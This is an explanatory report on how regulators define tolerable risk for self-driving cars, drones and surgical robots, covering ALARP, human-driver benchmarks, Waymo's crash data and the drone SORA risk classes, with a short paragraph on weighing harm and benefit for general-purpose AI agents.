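# How regulators set acceptable risk for self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots, and what could carry over to AI agents

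## What tolerable risk means, and who decides it for cars, drones and surgical robots

Tolerable risk is the level of risk that a society or regulator accepts in return for the benefits of an activity. British officials developed the idea in the 1980s for nuclear power stations and later extended it to all kinds of work. Regulators have since faced much the same question for self-driving cars, drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight, and surgical robots that cut bone or tissue, all of which act partly or wholly on their own. Any of these machines can kill someone. Regulators permit them on conditions that vary a good deal between fields, as does the wording officials use to state them.

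### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean the same thing in everyday speech. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the likelihood that it will do so, combined with how bad the harm would be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates danger at work, uses the example of a wet staircase in a guide for its new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*. The water is the hazard, and the size of the risk depends on such things as how many people use the stairs and how far they would fall.

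Engineers work with nearly the same definition. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. The paper then breaks the probability down into how often the machine misbehaves, how long it spends in places where misbehaviour could hurt somebody, and whether anyone can still avert the accident. For example, a car that brakes too late may kill a nearby pedestrian but does no harm on an empty road.

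Setting a tolerable risk also means choosing which harms to count. JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities that drafts common methods for drones, counted only three in its glossary: deaths on the ground, deaths in the air (from a collision with a crewed aircraft) and damage to critical infrastructure. Under the JARUS (2017) definitions, a bystander's arm broken by a drone would not count as harm in the risk assessment.

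Regulators have to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safety measures such as brakes, guards, training and warnings. It is never zero. For example, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) put the risk of death from electricity at about one in a million per person per year, or almost 60 deaths a year in a country of nearly 60 million people. A regulator who insisted on no deaths would have to cut off the supply, and with it the light, heating, lifts and life-support machines that, in HSE's judgement, save many more lives than electricity takes.

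The same holds for a car. Its developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, and Nolte and colleagues point out that a car cautious enough to avoid all danger would not provide the mobility people want from it. They warn that rules written with absolute safety in mind leave developers unsure what the law requires and could, at worst, keep the technology off the road.

HSE distinguished "tolerable" risk from "acceptable" risk. In HSE's sense, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for certain benefits, confident that it is worth taking and that somebody is controlling it properly. Some may still object to having it imposed on them. Drone regulators use the terms more loosely. JARUS defined "acceptable risk" as the level that people will accept "given the benefits gained", which is close to what HSE means by tolerable. Vehicle rules instead forbid "unreasonable risk", a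 residual risk too high to be accepted.

### Where to draw the line

British law mostly relies on the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Its meaning goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may decline a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously too much, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously justified.

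This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm would pay for a precaution only if the benefits exceeded the cost. Under ALARP, the firm must pay even when the cost exceeds the benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE admits that no formula can determine where that point lies, though the larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion a firm has to bear. In most cases inspectors avoid the calculation and compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the firm and the inspector have to weigh risk against sacrifice directly.

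A regulator can also set a fixed limit and rule out any risk above it. HSE suggested a limit of one death a year per 1,000 workers, and one per 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It regards an annual risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable" and would not usually ask for further precautions unless they are reasonably practicable. Between these two levels is the tolerable region, where ALARP mainly applies. HSE combined the methods because it found each inadequate on its own. Pure cost-benefit weighing sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear, and fixed limits tend to push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases.

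HSE wrote that the ceilings "rarely bite" in practice. Even in mining and quarrying, the actual death rate in 1999/2000 was one in 14,564. HSE also sometimes acts on risks that are low on average. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, which is near the floor, but HSE stepped up enforcement because some of the deaths happened after landlords skipped cheap safety checks. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likelier than one in 5,000 per year. This figure originated in a political judgment about the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had deemed the risks just tolerable after improvements to the site and discussion in Parliament.

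HSE says on its current website that it still relies on this framework, which dates from 1988, and that the principles have not changed. It is revising its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but HSE (2025) said it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

The remaining approach is to require that a new machine be no worse than what it replaces. Nolte and colleagues show that both the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles define unreasonable risk this way, as risk higher than that of a vehicle driven by a competent and careful human. Neither regulation defines "risk" itself. With this approach, regulators don't have to put a price on a life or choose a numerical risk limit, but they do have to assume that people who tolerate a given danger from a familiar source will tolerate as much from a new one.

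### Starr and the evidence on what people accept

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to find out what risks society had accepted in practice. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he reasoned that society arrives at a balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial, error and correction, so accident statistics should show where that balance lies. Economists call this method revealed preferences. Starr drew three tentative conclusions. People seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. The risk they accepted seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable. The death rate from disease seemed to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

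These relations did not hold up well. If they had, a regulator could have estimated the tolerable risk of a new machine almost directly from its benefits. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) fitted curves to Starr's own data and got an exponent of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about six for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had four data points, but only three were usable because Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards. The benefit estimates were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, while an equally defensible method gave at most about $100. Otway and Cohen did not doubt that personal control and choice affect what people accept, but they called any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative.

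Starr had claimed less than his readers supposed. In a letter from UCLA (1970) to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised the paper in the press, he wrote that he had not tried to advocate criteria and had stressed how approximate the analysis was. He did stand by the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure as a principal point, and it is the part of his work most relevant to autonomous machines. Passengers in driverless taxis and surgical patients choose to take a risk, but cyclists beside the taxis and people under drones do not. HSE's ceiling makes a similar allowance, though it differs between workers and the public by a factor of ten, far less than Starr's factor of a thousand.

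### Who decides

For cars, the most international body is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that many countries adopt, including some outside Europe. On 24 June 2026 the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a common method for validating such vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists two instruments: a UN Regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals,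 and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries that do not, such as the United States.

The EU belongs to the first group. The Council of the EU explains that the EU's main vehicle law, Regulation 2018/858, takes UN regulations into the EU approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. In Britain the Department for Transport is in charge, and under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving.

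In the United States, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they are built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, but it can investigate and order recalls. The standards cover a fairly small part of a vehicle and were written with human drivers in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes that this may hold back some automated designs. NHTSA also holds that no vehicle may present an unreasonable risk to safety, which covers everything the standards leave out.

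Vehicle rules often refer to the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives with varying assistance and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, and the human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system also drives only under set conditions, such as in one city in fair weather, but does not need a human to take over. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the system, not how safe the car is, so a Level 4 car may be more or less dangerous than a Level 2 car.

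Drone operators deal with aviation authorities. In the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the rules and national authorities decide most individual applications. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS) cannot grant permission, but it is important for its method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, in which an operator describes a planned flight and the authority judges the danger and sets conditions.

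Surgical robots fall under medical device law. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve most of them before sale. Under EU Regulation 2017/745, "notified bodies" examine the manufacturer's evidence. These are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that national governments designate for the task.

### Laws, standards and guidance, before and after

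Not all of these documents are legally binding. Anyone who breaks a law faces a penalty or loses the right to sell. A standard is usually a technical document that an industry or standards body agrees on, and it is voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory. NHTSA's "standards" are an exception because they are law. Guidance is official advice on how to comply. Nobody has to follow HSE's guidance, but those who do will normally have done enough to satisfy the law. Britain's Approved Codes of Practice fall between guidance and law. A firm may depart from such a code, but if taken to court, it must show that it complied with the law some other way.

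Timing matters as much as legal force. With approval before use, the manufacturer has to show that a machine is safe enough, and nobody outside a trial encounters it until an authority agrees. This causes delay, because officials have to write rules for a technology that hardly exists yet and acquire the expertise to judge it. Nolte and colleagues see this as a possible competitive disadvantage against countries with self-certification. Enforcement afterwards lets new designs out sooner, but it depends on someone noticing the defect and on the remedy reaching the machine, which often doesn't happen. The Congressional Research Service reports that only 67% of American cars recalled between 2010 and 2014 were repaired.

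Few regulators rely on one method. The HSE lets most employers choose their own precautions and prosecutes failures, but certain high-hazard activities need its consent before they start.

### Where usefulness enters a safety rule

Regulators rarely specify how much benefit a machine must provide to justify a given level of risk. They usually account for the benefit less explicitly.

One way to set tolerable risk for an automated car is to compare it with a human driver. Societies long ago accepted some road deaths in return for being able to travel, and a rule based on this comparison adopts the same tradeoff, so nobody has to estimate the automated car's benefit. The drawback is that a car that takes disabled people to hospital faces the same test as one that circles the block showing advertisements.

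Usefulness also affects the limits within which a machine may operate. A delivery drone kept over farmland endangers few people but also reaches few customers. Such limits can depend on the cost of refusing permission. In its planning advice, HSE is stricter about new housing beside a chemical plant than about existing houses, although the danger to residents may be identical, because turning down a plan costs little compared with altering what people have already built.

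The regulator openly weighs benefit against risk only in the third case. The FDA does this for medical devices, in a benefit-risk determination for each stated use. ALARP is a similar but narrower test. It compares the cost of one more precaution with the risk it would remove, and largely presupposes that the activity is worthwhile. Openly weighing the benefit can justify much larger risks. A patient with a fatal disease may sensibly accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in surgery, which is ten times the annual risk of death that HSE would tolerate for a worker.

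The same trade-off now arises for general-purpose AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue goals over many steps and are not built for one task. One agent might book a flight, rewrite a company's code and send email in its user's name. It can save people days of work, but it can also delete their records, spend their money or let an intruder into their systems. Someone, whether the developer, the customer or a regulator, has to decide how much of that harm to accept in return for the benefits. Whoever decides knows less about how the agent will be used than a vehicle authority knows about how a car will be used.

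## The careful and competent human driver as a yardstick

United Nations, EU and British rules for automated cars all rely on a human yardstick, a safety standard stated as a comparison with a person doing the same task. Officials who use one have to decide which human they mean, because drivers range from careful to drunk, and a car that is safer than the average driver may still be far more dangerous than a careful one.

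### Which human driver?

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three versions of the yardstick during a four-year review of automated vehicles. Option A would have required a car to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Option B would have required it to be as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Option C would have required only that it be safer overall than the average driver.

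No option won a majority. The commissions' joint report of January 2022 says that of 89 respondents, 24 chose Option C, 22 chose A, five chose B, and 38 wanted a variation or something else. Several developers favoured requiring the cars to be safer than the average driver, since a higher standard would delay the cars and their benefits. Some insurers and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents preferred the careful driver as the standard. Transport for London, which aims to end deaths and serious injuries on the capital's transport network by 2041, thought even that was too low.

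The choice between A and C matters because, as the Law Commissions put it, careful drivers cause very few accidents, while the average includes drivers who are distracted, drowsy, drunk, drugged or disqualified. Option B's few supporters thought it would be easier to measure than carefulness. Read literally, B permits no at-fault crashes, so it seems the strictest of the three. Yet the commissions ranked it below A, perhaps because a careless driver can go for years without causing a crash.

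German officials arrived at something close to Option C. An ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, advised the transport ministry (BMVI) that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) calls this "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, risks that engineers cannot remove do not rule out approval. The commission added that introducing safer systems might be an ethical duty, but it objected to forcing anyone to use them.

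Engineers now use the term "positive risk balance", usually to mean a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven vehicles. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting injuries, and using crash rates from the kind of roads where the car will drive instead of a national average. It also mentions stricter variants, such as comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers.

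The Law Commissions reported that nobody in their review had argued that the economic or social benefits of automated driving would justify more road injuries. Those benefits came up only as a reason not to set the safety standard even higher.

### The British Act and the draft principles

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard", and Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define safety any further. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), leaves the transport secretary to write the principles for judging a vehicle. These should aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

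Robotaxis that drive as well as a careful person would still make the roads more dangerous if they drew enough passengers away from buses, which are much safer than cars.

The UK government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to its *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The statement will have no effect until both Houses of Parliament approve it. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, which fits ministers' plan to lay it before Parliament in 2027 (UK government, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

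The draft, in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), puts the minimum at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. It has ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
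6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. take account of the territory where it operates.

Most of these describe how a car behaves, and only the sixth is clearly about results. An official authorising a car that has barely been driven in Britain cannot consult its crash record, but can observe how it approaches a junction. Members of the public in six workshops for the Department for Transport also described careful driving in terms of behaviour. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an equally concrete definition, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving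 examiner.

The government reasons that cars which behave like careful drivers will, as a fleet, be as safe as careful drivers. It gives no data to support this inference, which could be wrong. A car might signal, keep its distance and observe every speed limit but fail to recognise a person lying in the road. The transport secretary must therefore also report each year on how the authorised fleet has performed against both of the Act's aims. Ministers decided against a numerical target, partly because British fleets will for some time be too small to test whether they meet one.

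They rejected a standard above the careful driver for two main reasons. First, nobody had defined one that could be measured, and the behaviours respondents listed for a better-than-careful driver were largely the same as those for a careful one. Second, the new UN regulation on automated driving also uses the careful and competent driver, so a stricter British rule would burden developers with extra requirements and delay cars that might save lives.

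The measurement argument is weaker than it looks. The government concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping specifies a model of such a driver, but only for a few motorway situations. A regulator could also set the standard at human performance plus a margin, and respondents to the Law Commissions had suggested margins from 5% to 75%.

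The argument from delay is better, but it must be weighed against public opinion. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to the call for evidence, records complaints that human benchmarks are unambitious and comments that people expect automated cars to meet the standards of rail and aviation. The consultancy DG Cities found that a standard higher than that of a careful driver could significantly increase support for the technology.

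### Taking the bad drivers out of the baseline

Under the draft's tenth principle, a developer that compares its car with human drivers must use drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This lowers the crash rate the car is allowed, and an example with invented figures shows by how much.

Suppose drivers in one region cover a billion miles a year and have 1,000 injury crashes, or one per million miles. Drivers who are drunk, drugged, tired or distracted have 400 of those crashes but drive only 100 million of the miles, a rate of four per million. Everyone else has 600 crashes in 900 million miles, or about 0.67 per million. An automated fleet with 0.8 injury crashes per million miles would crash 20% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than a careful one.

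In general, if R is the crash rate of all drivers, c the share of crashes that bad drivers account for, and m their share of the miles, then

permitted rate = R × (1 − c) / (1 − m).

The share of miles driven by bad drivers, m, is hard to estimate. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody counts the miles that drunk drivers complete without incident. The permitted rate depends on this share. With c at 40%, the rate is 0.61 if bad drivers cover 2% of the miles and 0.75 if they cover 20%. If they cover 40%, removing them would change nothing. Even c is uncertain. One consultancy told the Law Commissions that drink, drugs, distraction and fatigue are behind more than 40% of deaths in crashes caused by human error, but the commissions did not endorse the figure.

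The sum also assigns each crash to a single driver. But drunk drivers hit careful ones, and they will hit automated cars too, so even a perfect driver would have some crashes.

The choice of places and cars for the baseline matters just as much. Koopman (2024) notes that deaths per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between American states, and that the average American car is about 12 years old, so it lacks recent safety equipment. Comparing a new robotaxi with all the cars around it therefore partly measures the difference in the cars' ages. British insurers and the testing centre Thatcham Research wanted the human in the comparison to have the best driver assistance on the market.

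### The case for early deployment

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made a well-known case against waiting for self-driving cars to be perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains their reasoning.

The argument begins with an undisputed figure, the more than 37,000 people killed on American roads in 2016. Its next premise is that a car 10% safer than the average driver starts saving lives as soon as it replaces one. This holds if the cars really are 10% safer and the drivers they replace are average. They would save fewer lives, or none, if they mostly replaced sober professional drivers.

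Kalra and Groves then assume that automated cars improve with experience, so a large fleet becomes safe sooner than a small one. A delay would therefore lead to more deaths, both from crashes that the early cars would have prevented and from slower improvement afterwards. They modelled 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them.

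In one scenario, Americans could buy self-driving cars 10% safer than the average human driver in 2020, and by 2035 the cars were about 90% safer. This saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the paired scenario, regulators waited for nearly perfect cars and sales began in 2040. This saved 580,000 lives by 2070, even though drivers switched to the cars faster.

The 2020 launch did not happen, so these figures are out of date, but the reasoning still applies. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from 20 years of waiting. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a much weaker one against requiring the standard of a careful driver instead of an average one, if developers could close that gap in a year or two.

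The argument also needs the public to stay calm. Kalra said that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that this had no influence on the work.)

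### What an average can hide

Kalra and Groves compared total deaths, but a total can fall while some people's risk rises. If a fleet killed 300 fewer car occupants a year and 100 more pedestrians, it would have a positive risk balance of 200 lives, but it would have made people in cars safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. This is a large problem in cities. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries, compared with 575 car occupants, according to Transport for London's evidence to the Law Commissions. People outside cars also never chose to share the road with a driverless car, and Starr maintained this distinction between chosen and imposed risks.

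The German commission addressed this with a rule that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. It would allow engineers to program a car to minimise the number of victims only if that reduced the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. A fleet that endangers pedestrians to benefit passengers fails this test because everyone knows in advance which group will be worse off.

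Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, would not let the risk rise for any group, and asks in particular about children, disabled pedestrians and cyclists. The British draft is less firm, since under its sixth principle vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to a group, which seems to allow a proportionate one. But elsewhere in the consultation, the UK government writes that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. It would be useful for Parliament to ask the government which of the two positions it holds.

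Automated cars may also make mistakes that people rarely make. A tired driver who misjudges a bend affects one car's driving, but a software fault is present in every car that runs the same version. The accounting firm KPMG argued to the Law Commissions that such errors can multiply and are hard to correct in complex models. A successful correction reaches the whole fleet, which is not possible with human drivers. Still, a good average safety record over past miles is weak evidence about faults that have not yet appeared or about future software versions.

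The robotaxi company Cruise shut down its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But according to Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise's data had seemed to show that its cars were far safer than human drivers.

Koopman's main objection is legal. A driver owes a duty of care to other people on the road, and a court judges negligence by what the driver did on that occasion. Someone who runs a red light and kills a cyclist cannot use 30 years without an accident as a defense. Koopman holds that when a computer takes over the driving, the question is still whether a human who drove that way would have been negligent, and that statistics about the rest of the fleet are irrelevant.

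Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving between 2009 and 2018. The Law Commissions also worried that if automated cars only had to match the average, as under Option C, an occasional crash of the sort a drunk driver causes would fall within the permitted rate, and the regulator would have to treat it as acceptable.

Someone who defends judging safety by averages can answer that a court decides who must pay for one crash, while a regulator decides whether thousands of cars may stay on the road. Withdrawing a fleet that prevents ten deaths for each one it causes would lead to more deaths, even if the car drove very badly in the fatal crash. The Law Commissions' own scheme works roughly this way. A regulator could fine a company whose car broke a road rule, or order improvements. But it would not withdraw permission over incidents within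 the tolerance unless they seemed likely to recur often enough to breach the overall standard.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, keep positive risk balance as one criterion and add others, including no negligent driving, no transfer of risk to vulnerable people and conformity with industry safety standards. They argue that average risk alone is not enough. They seem to be right, and the British draft already partly addresses their concern, because officials can check a single crash against a list of careful behaviours, which they cannot do with a crash rate.

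### Waymo's crash record

The best data come from the robotaxi company Waymo. The British consultation cites Waymo's results from 56.7 million miles of driving, up to January 2025. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

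| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault, and any injury to anyone involved. There is no sign in its figures that risk has moved from passengers to other road users. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, those that injured cyclists were 86% below, and those that injured motorcyclists were 82% below, though Waymo does not report children or disabled people separately. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury against an expected 169.

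The published rates imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals using an exact method for rare events. For three crashes, that method gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the more serious doubts are about the benchmark.

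Human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts for this in the figure for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the human record probably looks better than it is in those two rows. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. This matters a good deal because the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

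The age of the cars explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so its results bear directly on Option C and only indirectly on the British standard. If careful drivers had a third fewer crashes than the average, as in the invented example above, they would have about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average. Waymo does use a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but only to test how its software avoids collisions,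 because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

None of this would settle an application in Britain. The draft principles call for comparisons with British drivers in comparable places, and the Law Commissions noted that death rates in some American states are more than four times as high as Britain's. A company's cars could therefore outperform American drivers by a wide margin and British drivers by a much smaller one. Waymo also does not yet publish a separate result for fatal crashes. Deaths are so rare per mile that even 271.3 million miles are too few for a statistically significant comparison.

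## Numerical risk targets for drones and self-driving cars

A numerical target is a maximum rate of harm per unit of exposure, such as deaths per hour of operation. European aviation authorities use one for drones, and the EU suggests one for self-driving cars, but Britain has decided against setting one for cars. Officials who use a numerical target don't have to define a careful human, although they usually base the number on risks that people already live with. Checking whether a machine meets the target can take many years when the harm is as rare as a death.

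### One death per million flight hours

Many drone flights are too dangerous for the EU's general rules but not dangerous enough to need the kind of certification an airliner needs. An operator planning such a flight carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current version, 2.5, and EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains a slightly adapted one for the EU.

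The target for people on the ground is less than one death per million flight hours. The limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per ten million hours where pilots look out for one another, and one per billion hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. The stricter limit makes sense if that is where the big airliners fly. With five people in a light aircraft and 500 in an airliner, both limits come to one death per two million hours.

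JARUS chose these figures so that drones would endanger outsiders no more than crewed aviation does, a level of risk it assumes society has accepted. EASA's *Comment-Response Document*, which replies to critics of its proposed rules for high-risk drones, gives some of the background. JARUS had earlier found that deaths on the ground were about 100 times rarer than fatal accidents in crewed aviation. The least demanding target for crewed aircraft is one accident per 10,000 hours, and a hundredth of that is one per million hours, the same as SORA's target.

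Only the deaths of outsiders count toward the target. The crew and anyone else who agrees to take part are supposed to give informed consent, and the operator handles their safety separately. JARUS's 2017 glossary also included damage to critical infrastructure, but version 2.5 leaves that to a separate assessment because countries differ in how seriously they take such damage. JARUS prefers to measure deaths because they are well defined and almost always reported.

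A limit per flight hour also does not cap the risk to any one person. Suppose delivery drones fly 100,000 hours a year over a town of 10,000 people and exactly meet the target. They would kill someone about once in ten years, and each resident's annual risk of being killed would be one in 100,000. That is ten times the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, though well below its limit of one in 10,000 for members of the public. Doubling the flight hours would double the risk to residents, and the operators would still meet the target.

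### From the target to a permitted crash rate

Nobody can count deaths on a drone route that does not exist yet. SORA therefore works backwards from the target to something an engineer can influence, which is how often the operator loses control of the drone:

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × people hit per crash × share of hits that kill.

Suppose 1,000 people live in each square kilometre under the route, and a crashing drone hits anyone within an area of 100 square metres. A square kilometre is a million square metres, so a crash hits 0.1 people on average. If every hit kills, ten crashes cause one death on average. A target of one death per million hours then allows ten crashes per million hours, or one per 100,000 hours.

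The crash area depends mainly on the drone's size and speed. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes the JARUS model, in which the drone glides down at 35 degrees and hits anyone standing in its path. For drones more than a metre across, the model also includes the slide along the ground until the drone is too slow to kill. For a one-metre drone, the model gives about five square metres, and EASA's standard value is 6.5.

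Operators look up an "intrinsic ground risk class" in a grid instead of doing this calculation. The class depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the population density of the most crowded part of the area where it might come down. The version of the grid below adds EASA's crash areas.

| People per km² | Drone up to 1 m | Up to 3 m | Up to 8 m | Up to 20 m | Up to 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
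| *Crash area (m²)* | *6.5* | *65* | *650* | *6,500* | *65,000* |
| Participants only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA | outside SORA | outside SORA |

Below the "participants only" row, each step down or to the right multiplies the expected number of victims by about ten and raises the class by one. The operator can then lower the class with precautions, by roughly one point for each 90% cut in risk. The class drops by one or two points if roofs would stop the drone. Flying when or where fewer people are about also lowers it by one or two, and watching the ground during the flight lowers it by one. A parachute, or anything else that softens the impact, can lower it by one or two. SORA does not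 cover flights that remain above class 7, so the operator must change the plan or discuss other routes, such as certification, with the authority.

The operator next works out an air risk class, from a to d, based on how often the drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. The likelihood depends on the altitude, whether the flight is near an airport or over a town, and whether controllers manage the airspace. Class a is for unusual airspace, such as a block closed to other traffic. Flying at quiet times can lower the class. The operator must then show that the drone or its crew can detect and avoid any remaining traffic.

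The ground and air classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. In air class a, the SAIL is one below the ground class, with a minimum of I. Air class b requires at least SAIL II, class c requires at least IV, and class d always requires VI. Each level implies a maximum rate of losing control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper on drones that escape their permitted area, gives this rate as 10 to the power of minus the SAIL. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) lists the evidence about the drone's design that an EU operator needs at each level.

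| SAIL | Permitted losses of control | Evidence about the design in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 flight hours | mostly declarations |
| II | 1 in 100 | mostly declarations |
| III | 1 in 1,000 | mostly declarations |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 | EASA report verifying the design |
| V | 1 in 100,000 | type certificate, as for crewed aircraft |
| VI | 1 in 1,000,000 | type certificate, as for crewed aircraft |

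"Loss of control" includes any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence", even if the drone happens to land safely.

An authority usually checks the operator against 17 safety objectives, including design, maintenance, training and bad weather, rather than measuring these rates. JARUS holds that an operator who meets the objectives at the right level will also meet the target. The whole method depends on this assumption, and parts of it have little data behind them. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), an industry white paper, reports a consensus among manufacturers and operators that the assumed odds of a drone flying out of its area are unrealistic and not based on real data. Firms that want lighter rules have an interest in that conclusion, but EASA has made a similar admission about its own figures for high-risk drones.

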